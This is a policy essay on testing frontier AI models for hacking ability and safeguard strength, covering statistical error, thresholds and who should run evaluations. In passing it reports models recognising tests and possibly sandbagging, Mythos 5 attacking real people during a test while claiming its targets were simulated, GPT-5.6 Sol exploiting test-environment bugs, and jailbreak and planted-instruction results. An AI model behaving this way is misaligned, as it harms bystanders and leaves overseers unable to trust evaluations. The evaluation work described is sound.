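The simpler substitute for a real attack is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes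 32 steps to complete, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The range was easier than most real targets. Nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but AISI could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. An official would need other evidence to claim that Mythos could empty a bank's accounts.

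Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. Mythos Preview did not finish the institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", which is about industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so the failure was no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Tests of safeguards can also fail to measure what matters. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. They also gave it ten tasks that required building exploits step by step, without stating a malicious purpose, and it never refused. A regulator who had used only the first test would have approved safeguards that did nothing in the second.

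Academic benchmarks, the standard task sets researchers use to compare models, have similar weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure qualities, such as reasoning or safety, that have no agreed definition, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Government testers have built some better benchmarks, but CAISI also uses public ones, so the review is relevant to its work too.

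A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest score possible. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit 898 real flaws to run its own code on the target. Its developers told Epoch AI that this is possible for only about 60–70% of the flaws, so a model that scores 60% has exploited nearly all the flaws it could. If a legislator set the threshold for a restriction at 70%, assuming that 100% was achievable, the restriction might never apply to any model.

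### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. If they don't try hard enough, a dangerous model looks safe. The clearest example is the computing budget, which can be set in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A larger budget lets a model try more approaches. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

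On its shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but without the cap the newest ones succeed so often that it could no longer measure differences between them. The cap makes sense for tracking progress over the years, but capped results would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

Small choices in how a test is run also affect its result. CAISI used a prompt supplied by GLM-5.2's developer for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Testers also count attempts differently. OpenAI reports whether a model completes each of its ranges in at least one of 16 attempts, while UK AISI reports how often single attempts succeed. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, so the same model could score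 10% or 81%. The higher figure is more accurate for an attacker who can easily retry, and the lower one for an attacker whom defenders would catch after the first failure.

Whether testers should try equally hard with every model depends on what they want to know. To rank models fairly, they should give each one the same budget and the same agent software, which lets a model run commands and see the results. To find out the worst a model could do, they should tune everything to that model, as a determined attacker would. AISI says it made no such special effort with open-weight models and so probably underestimated them slightly. The 4-to-7-month gap it measured between open and closed models may therefore be a little too large.

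Testers must also have the right version. After its first report, UK AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones twice as often and completed Cooling Tower for the first time. According to Epoch AI, some people who argued in the spring that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were citing results for the earlier version, while Anthropic's partners were using the newer one. A restriction should name the exact version that was tested.

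A newer difficulty is that models can often tell when people are testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do worse on purpose at a dangerous task.

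In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

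Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model that recognises the test may be behaving well for that reason. Similarly, success in a test of ability is stronger evidence than failure. A model that builds a working exploit has shown that it can, whether or not it thought it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have held back, or the testers may have given it too few tokens or a bad prompt.

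### Statistical error

Suppose that a rule restricts any model able to solve more than half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. Testers pick 20 such tasks at random, and the model solves 12. Its score is 60%, which looks like a breach. But with another 20 tasks it might have solved 9 or 14. The Wilson formula, a standard method, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

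Here *p* is the score (0.6), *n* is the number of tasks (20), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which is a range calculated so that about 95 of every 100 such ranges contain the true rate. The formula gives an interval of 39% to 78%. Since 50% is well inside that interval, the test can't show whether the model's true rate is above or below 50%. With 20 tasks, the model would have to solve at least 15 for the whole interval to be above 50%. With 100 tasks, solving 60 would be just enough, since the interval would run from 50.2% to 69.1%.

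Repeated attempts at the same tasks are a poor substitute for more tasks. UK AISI compares models over time on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. That makes 350 attempts, but a model that has learned one trick may solve the same task all five times, and only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level. When the institute estimates its trend lines, it allows for this by randomly resampling both tasks and attempts 1,000 times and measuring how much the results change.

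Most published results on The Last Ones come from only ten attempts per model. The Wilson formula gives these intervals for them:

| Model | Attempts that finished the range | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

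The newer Mythos Preview finished twice as often as GPT-5.5, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 37% of such comparisons. Other tests, including the exploit benchmarks that Epoch AI combined, are better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead. The average number of steps is also more informative than the count of finished attempts, because it includes steps from the attempts that failed.

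A test is reliable if repeating it on the same model gives the same result. Statistical error is only one reason why a score might change. In its own assessment of July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building. About two weeks later, CAISI and UK AISI reported a score of 24% in a joint report. The first score had a standard error of 0.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and a difference in the set-up is a likelier one. The gap would hardly matter in a survey of the field, but if the threshold for a restriction were 23%, it could decide whether the developer's model was restricted.

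Testing safeguards takes more attempts, because testers are looking for something rare. Suppose they make 100 attempts to jailbreak a model and all fail. If the true success rate were 3%, the chance of 100 straight failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the testers can rule out only rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives roughly the same limit. An attacker with a 3% chance on each try would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. To rule out rates above 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

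Even that assumes the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers. If nobody on the team thinks of a particular trick, the test will miss it, though it may work almost every time once someone posts it online. The thousands of hours that testers spent attacking Fable 5 were good evidence that jailbreaks were hard to find, but they could not show that there were none.

### What one jailbreak proves

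A single successful jailbreak is enough to refute a developer's claim that nobody can get past its filter. Officials who want to restrict the model need to know more, including how reliably the jailbreak works and how good the resulting answers are.

Testers can easily forget to measure the quality of the answers. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and measured how much relevant detail each answer contained. The most effective jailbreak tended to make the answers to malicious hacking requests less detailed. A tester who counted only refusals could have reported a jailbreak as a success even though it made the model less useful to an attacker.

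A jailbreak that works on only one request in a thousand could still be very serious if that request is for help making a pandemic virus. Officials therefore can't infer how much harm a jailbreak could do from the fact that it exists, or dismiss the harm because the first demonstration was trivial.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published more evaluations of Chinese models than any other US body. These evaluations have improved noticeably and are a plausible basis for a future ban.

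The first big evaluation came out in September 2025, when CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Lutnick introduced the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

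Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that the report mixed up different ways of using the model. DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to servers in China, but someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home sends nothing. This is a good objection to any argument for banning the weights because of the app's risks. It doesn't apply to the results on jailbreaks and planted instructions, which concern how the model behaves, not where its data goes.

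CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. The 94% figure is therefore a useful warning to a company that wants to build a chatbot on DeepSeek, but it matters much less when deciding whether to restrict the model to keep it from criminals, who would remove the safeguards anyway.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and concluded that it was still worse at hacking than even older American models such as Claude Opus 4. The table of scores has no error bars. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, the gap was clear enough, at 50.5% against 66.7%. On Cybench the scores were 40.0% and 46.9%, a difference of about three tasks in the standard 40-task version.

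CAISI was more careful when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, kept two of them private so that the model could not have trained on the answers, and published 95% intervals. It combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is 1/(1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)), so it is 50% when the two are equal.

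CAISI scores models' abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, but the model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked for its own report.

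That is a good argument against letting developers choose their own tests. But the eight-month figure is an average over five fields, including mathematics and natural science, and hacking counts for only one fifth of it. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score from only part of the benchmark. An official who wanted to restrict the model because of hacking should look at hacking tests. AISI found a smaller gap on its short hacking tasks, where DeepSeek V4 did about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. The gap is therefore about five months, more than seven, or about eight, depending on the test.

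A second team has come close to replicating a test result for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and UK AISI reached the same conclusion using its own short tasks. This is more convincing than one team running its test twice, because two teams with different tests are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The agreement was not complete, since GLM-5.2 only matched the older Claude Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's ranges.

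The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, in a hurry, between its launch and the release of its weights. CAISI called the results preliminary. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3's overall hacking score rested on ExploitBench alone, whose 41 tasks all concern flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. CAISI disclosed this and gave the score a wider uncertainty interval than other models' scores. Such an interval accounts for chance variation within the benchmark, but not for uncertainty about whether skill at attacking Chrome carries over to hospital records or power stations.

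Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for top American models. The institutes did not name those models, so another laboratory can't repeat the comparison. The unnamed models were presumably newer than Mythos Preview, which had scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment. The testers were right to switch off the American models' outer safeguards to measure ability, but the public versions keep those safeguards on, so the results are less informative about what an ordinary criminal could get from each model.

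None of these tests compares people who have the model with people who don't. UK AISI timed human experts on over a third of its short tasks, but only to judge how hard the tasks are. To find out how much a model helps novices, testers would have to give it to one group of novices and only ordinary tools to another. In an invented example, 15 of 50 novices complete a task with the model and 10 of 50 complete it without. The model seems to add 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about minus 7 to plus 27, so it may not have helped at all. To detect a real difference of that size reliably, testers would need nearly 300 people in each group.

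### Fixing the threshold beforehand

Officials who see the scores before choosing the threshold can always find one that a model they dislike has crossed, even if they are acting honestly. Suppose a harmless model takes 19 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. If one occurs and officials announce that the model failed an important test, their statement will be true but misleading.

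The choice of test can also determine which company is restricted. In CAISI's figures, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored well above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57.2% to 40.7%) but slightly below it on a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges (65.6% to 70.5%), though the second gap is small enough to be chance. A threshold of 50% on ExploitBench would have restricted only Mythos Preview, while a threshold of 68% on the challenges would have restricted only GPT-5.5. Either rule might be defensible if officials had adopted it before the models existed.

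A usable rule would have to name the tests, the version of the model, the token budget, the number of attempts and the agent software. It would also have to say what happens when the interval includes the threshold, as it does for the model that solved 12 of 20 tasks. If the government has to prove that a model is over the threshold, the whole interval should lie above it, and this model stays available. If the developer has to prove that the model is under the threshold, the whole interval should lie below it, and this model is blocked. The people who write the rule should decide who has the burden of proof before they know whose model it will affect.

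Thresholds go out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that UK AISI raised its estimate of the speed of progress twice within a few months. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. By that point Mythos Preview was solving the six longest tasks in the institute's short suite every time, so a better model could not have scored higher on them.

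If officials had decided in April to restrict any model that could finish The Last Ones, the rule would have covered only Mythos Preview. By late July it would have covered at least five more models, including Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to release publicly. That doesn't make the threshold wrong, since a dangerous ability is still dangerous when more models have it. But a rule needs a review date, and reasons for any change that don't depend on whose model has just met the threshold.

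### Acting on a young science

Tests can go wrong in so many ways that a developer could fairly ask why it should lose a product over the results, especially when the people who run the tests still have open questions about how to run them. AISI warns against reading any single benchmark result as "a precise measure of AI capability", and NIST has announced a list of key practices and open questions from an international network of bodies that work on AI measurement.

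But a test too imprecise to support a fine threshold can still establish a large, repeated difference. Kimi K3 scored 0 out of 41 on the most serious kind of exploit, with a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 9%. The best models averaged 20 out of 41, with an interval of 34% to 64%. Better prompting might have narrowed that gap, but luck does not explain it. Officials could rely on this result to reject a claim that Kimi K3 was as dangerous as the best American models in July. They could not rely on the ten-attempt results to rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5.

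The opposite worry is that governments that wait for certainty will never act. UK AISI's work on defended networks shows how long the wait can be. In its first report on Mythos Preview, the institute said it needed test ranges with defences to learn whether such models threatened well-protected organisations. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published about eight months later in December, gives results from three new ranges with stronger security. By then, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on them as Mythos 5.

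Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that the defences included real-time antivirus software. On one range, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, and neither finished the hardest range. Those counts are too small to show that the models are equal, but they show that both can sometimes get past basic defences, which nobody could have demonstrated in April. A government that had refused to consider any restriction until it had this evidence would have received it after the ability could no longer be withdrawn.

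The standard of evidence should therefore depend on what the government wants to do and on the consequences of a mistake. A mistaken delay to a closed model makes its users wait some weeks, but a mistaken decision to let a developer publish weights can't be reversed. A score of 12 out of 20 on an ordinary hacking test is a good reason to run another 80 tasks, and perhaps to delay a release for the days this takes, but not to take a model away from people who already use it.

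## Who should develop and run the tests

The evidence behind the June order came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, used its models as a Glasswing partner and sold AI models of its own. Nobody has shown that these interests affected its report. But when officials act on evidence a company brings them, they rely on a test the company designed and a model it chose. The signatories of the open letter wanted the government to develop evaluations jointly with industry and academia instead, but did not say who should do which part of the work.

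### What joint development involves

Somebody has to choose the threats worth testing for, such as an intruder who wants to shut down a hospital's computers. Somebody then writes tasks that show whether a model would help, and decides what score should trigger a restriction. Testers then run the tasks on a particular model, and somebody interprets the scores.

Each party has something the others lack. Intelligence agencies and the police know which attackers exist and what they have tried, much of which is classified. Developers have the model, including versions without safeguards, and the staff who know best how to get it to perform well. University researchers and independent testers know how to design an experiment, and they earn credit from their colleagues for finding faults in other people's tests.

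In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues ask first who is capable of writing a given test, then who is suitable. A capable organisation has the expertise, the money, enough access to the model and, for some subjects, security clearances. A suitable one can work quickly and has no strong reason to want a flattering result. They apply these criteria to three cases. The first is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon. They think a government institute should write this test itself, because the work may require classified information and deep access to the model. The other two cases test whether a model helps people use published biology, and whether it helps with hacking when testers have only ordinary access. Much less of this material is secret, so they would have governments pay several outside groups to write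 the tests. They would also consider requiring developers to write some, as long as officials can verify that those tests work.

Companies can safely help with the stages that outsiders can check, but not with the others. If OpenAI contributes a hacking task, an outsider can run it and see whether it works. Researchers at UC Berkeley have already cooperated with companies in this way, creating the exploit benchmark ExploitGym with OpenAI and other frontier developers. Rivals who write tasks together can also notice when one of them proposes tasks that suit its own model. But nobody can check in the same way whether 50% is the right threshold, and each company has an obvious interest in where it is set. CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed that the choice of threshold can decide which company faces a restriction.

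A reasonable division of the work would be:

| Stage | Government | Developers | Universities and outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats | Leads, using what it knows about attackers | Report new abilities they see in training | Point out threats that officials neglect |
| Writing tasks | Writes the classified ones | Contribute tasks and expertise | Write most of the others and check the developers' tasks |
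| Setting thresholds | Decides | Comment | Comment |
| Running tests | Runs the classified ones | Supply the model and technical help | Run the others and repeat some |
| Interpreting results | Decides what follows from them | Reply in writing | Give an independent opinion |

Evidence from other industries gives some support for this. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a comparison of nine auditing systems. Public bodies, or private auditors appointed by those bodies, tended to do more of the testing and judging where risks were high and information was sensitive. According to the same comparison, too much government involvement can make a system inefficient.

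Separating the stages also has a drawback, because people who did not write a test can easily misread its results. For example, Mythos Preview's failure on UK AISI's "Cooling Tower" range was easy to mistake for a lack of skill with industrial equipment. Test writers therefore have to document their tests thoroughly. The model's developer should also be able to explain a result or object to it, but should have no vote on what it means.

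### Who tests models now

Developers do most of the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a two-stage process in which a company's staff first assess what a model can do, then how well its safeguards work. Outside assessors can support either stage "where appropriate", and in practice the company usually decides when that is.

CAISI depends on agreements with AI companies to test their models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers let CAISI test models before release, often with the safeguards weakened or removed.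 Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not announce any requirement that developers delay a release after a bad result, or any rule on what CAISI may publish.

Taxpayers fund CAISI, but its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also had an unstable year. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. In the autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials also told the Associated Press, whose story ABC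 News carried, that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report in The Information that three senior staff would move to the White House and answer to two officials there, including Sean Cairncross, to whom the open letter was addressed.

Some critics fear that the White House could now alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hope that the connection will bring the centre influence and money. Even if it does, the arrangement is poorly suited to restricting models, because outsiders have little reason to believe a finding against a model when the people who want it withdrawn also supervise its testers.

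UK AISI also relies on developers' consent, since no British law requires them to let it test their models before release. Developers have often agreed. UK AISI received two versions of Mythos Preview and attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and it was still publishing results in December. US officials do not control it, so it can give a useful second opinion on a US decision, though British ministers have interests of their own.

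METR, an outside evaluator, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their models. Donors, including UK AISI, fund it. METR does not take money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Its founder listed this access among METR's conflicting incentives (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*).

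METR's freedom to publish has varied between projects. In its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that this work was not an audit. It got much better terms for a pilot that began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them, and none of the four could veto the public report. But each could redact its confidential information, and could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of that information.

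METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how this affected the result. METR needed good relations with the companies, so it challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That last choice matters here because an official who wants to restrict one company's model has to know whether a rival's model is just as dangerous. Under internal rules described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff are also told not to use non-public information to comment on developers.

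In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, as well as a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR (2026) says that this review did not change its conclusions and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

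Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who run them. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) asks clients to pay a fair market price, rules out any payment that depends on the outcome, and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. Apollo shares sensitive findings selectively and redacts what it publishes. It has since decided to become a for-profit public benefit corporation, and Apollo Research (2026) announced a separate team to sell products for monitoring AI agents. Apollo could therefore evaluate a developer that also buys those products.

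Evaluators depend on developers under either funding model. METR could survive losing any one company's goodwill, but it needs that goodwill to test the company's unreleased models. Apollo's clients can hire another evaluator. An evaluator can insist on better terms. FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it keeps the right to publish anything that is not confidential and has turned down contracts that restricted this right. But a developer that can choose its evaluator can pick one that demands less.

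### Three designs

One proposal for making testers less dependent on AI companies is to use federally funded research and development centres, which do research for government agencies without being part of them. Executive Order 14409, the order of 2 June on vetting models before release, lets the National Security Agency both write the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding an outside assessor, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

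This would make the assessor independent of Anthropic but not of the government. These centres work for the Defense Department, which has been in court with Anthropic since it labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre at the Commerce Department instead, but that department issued the June order. A centre could work well for classified tests, because few others are allowed to see the material, but it would need protection from its sponsoring agency. A fixed term for its director and a right to record disagreement with the agency would help.

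The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes a common system that developers can opt into and fund through fees. An independent clearinghouse accredits the auditors and decides which auditor examines which company. Suppose an auditor's only clients are three developers that each pay it $2 million a year. If it writes a harsh report and one of them leaves, it loses a third of its income. If the clearinghouse pays the auditor and chooses its next assignment, the offended developer can't punish it.

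The Federation is right to focus on who picks the auditor, but it exaggerates when it writes that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on tests run by companies or by vendors they select, since CAISI and UK AISI also test models. The proposal's weakest point is that the fees are optional, so a company that expects a bad report can stay out, and officials would most want to examine that company. Congress could require membership above some level of capability, though the clearinghouse would then have great power over who may enter the market.

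Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a third design in July 2026, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). US brokerage firms fund FINRA, which supervises them and is itself supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing.

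An industry-funded body could pay salaries that CAISI cannot, which is an advantage when much of the expertise is in private companies. But the arrangement resembles that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest by giving public members more seats on its board than the industry has. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn in their article that this safeguard may not last, because the public members can acquire conflicts of their own. They also point out that a body with early access to every frontier model would be an exceptional target for spies, and that governments in Brussels or Tokyo would be slow to accept its standards.

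Nguyen and colleagues would therefore use only neutral, non-industry funds to decide what "safe" and "tested" mean, and have companies pay for shared testing equipment and software. This is the best idea in any of the three designs, because it uses the industry's money where it can do the least damage. But companies now grant access release by release and under non-disclosure agreements, so even an independently funded evaluator can examine only the models that companies let it see.

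The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of harm, ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Any new body, whichever of these designs it follows, should therefore be required to avoid all three failures. The Center's example of failure is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

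The condition about harms to ordinary people is the hardest to apply here. Testing whether a model can build exploits doesn't help someone worried about an AI system that rejects job applicants. But a body that advises on security restrictions can reasonably limit itself to security, provided nobody presents a pass as proof that the model is safe in general.

### Capture and exclusion

Companies can capture a testing body by hiring its staff, buying its other services or knowing more than it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) borrows several remedies from established professions, including public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on selling other services to audited companies. Such limits would affect Apollo's monitoring products if Apollo became an official auditor.

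A sudden change of ownership is harder to guard against. The US government once made Scale AI an outside evaluator. Under the arrangement, officials would create benchmarks and independent firms would run the tests. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* presents this as a new phase of public-private cooperation. In June 2025 Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company. An accreditation scheme should automatically suspend an evaluator's accreditation after such a purchase until someone has reviewed it.

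Strict rules on conflicts of interest could also leave too few testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in frontier companies. If a government excluded all of them from every stage, it would lose much of the knowledge it needs to write good tasks. A better rule would let them write tasks if they disclose their interests, but bar them from setting thresholds or deciding verdicts for companies they own shares in or those companies' competitors.

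The other danger is that the largest companies help to design a system that only they can afford. Suppose a full evaluation costs $2 million. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 40% for a start-up with $5 million. Setting fees in proportion to revenue would lower the price for small companies, but not the staff time needed to deal with testers. Small developers whose models are far below the dangerous level should be able to show this with a cheap preliminary test and then be exempt from the full evaluation.

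Developers of open-weight models have a different problem. A safeguard test might require the developer to monitor users and close suspicious accounts, which is impossible when people run the model on their own computers. Every open-weight model would fail, however weak it was. A government may decide that some models are too dangerous to release openly, but it should decide that directly, on evidence about what they can do, and not by accident because companies with closed models wrote the safeguard test. Open-weight developers should therefore help write the tasks, even though many cannot afford a lobbyist in Washington.

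Testing open models properly may also take more work before release. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that testers should be able to retrain an open model, since criminals will be able to. After release, though, any university with enough computers can examine the weights without asking permission, a kind of independent scrutiny that closed models do not get.

A common fund could help pay for independent assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an independently managed fund, with entry requirements for assessors such as a record of testing models and strong security. Industry, academia and nonprofits would help write these requirements. However, if the required record were too long, the fund would keep paying the same few evaluators.

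### The encryption competitions

NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, has dealt with both dangers before, in choosing encryption algorithms, which scramble data so that only someone with the key can read it. In the 1970s, the US government adopted an algorithm that IBM had designed with secret advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). Part of the design protected against a method of attack that was still secret. Because of the secrecy, critics distrusted even this sound part of the design, and they suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness.

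NIST held an open competition when it needed a replacement. In 1997 it published draft criteria, took comments on them and invited anyone in the world to submit an algorithm. Fifteen candidates qualified, and their designers had to publish every detail and agree to give up royalties if they won. The designers then tried to break one another's algorithms, as did other cryptographers. At the first conference, listeners found weaknesses in Deutsche Telekom's entry almost as soon as its designers had presented it. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999, chose the winner in October 2000 and published a long explanation of its choice. The winner, Rijndael, came from two Belgian researchers and beat entries from IBM and RSA, two of the biggest names in the field.

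The competition worked because competitors could contribute a lot without judging the result. IBM's cryptographers had a strong incentive to find a flaw in Rijndael, but they had to show any flaw publicly, and NIST made the decision. Outsiders can also contribute a lot. In 2022, during a later competition for algorithms that can resist quantum computers, two researchers in Belgium broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on one processor core, after it had withstood more than four years of public scrutiny.

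NIST could hold a similar competition for AI tests. Companies, universities and hobbyists would submit tasks meant to measure a dangerous ability, and others would try to show that a model could get a high score without having it. They would find many flawed tasks. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment so often that METR did not consider its own measurements robust. A start-up could take part by submitting one good task or exposing one bad one, which takes far fewer resources than holding a seat on a regulator's board.

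However, unlike a cryptographic algorithm, an AI test becomes weaker when it is published in full, because developers can train models on the answers. NIST would have to publish the method and some sample tasks but keep the scored tasks private. It has some experience of this from a programme it launched in July 2026, which tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment, though the first tasks are about analysing images. Outsiders could still look for flaws in the sample tasks, and a few cleared reviewers from different institutions could check the private ones.

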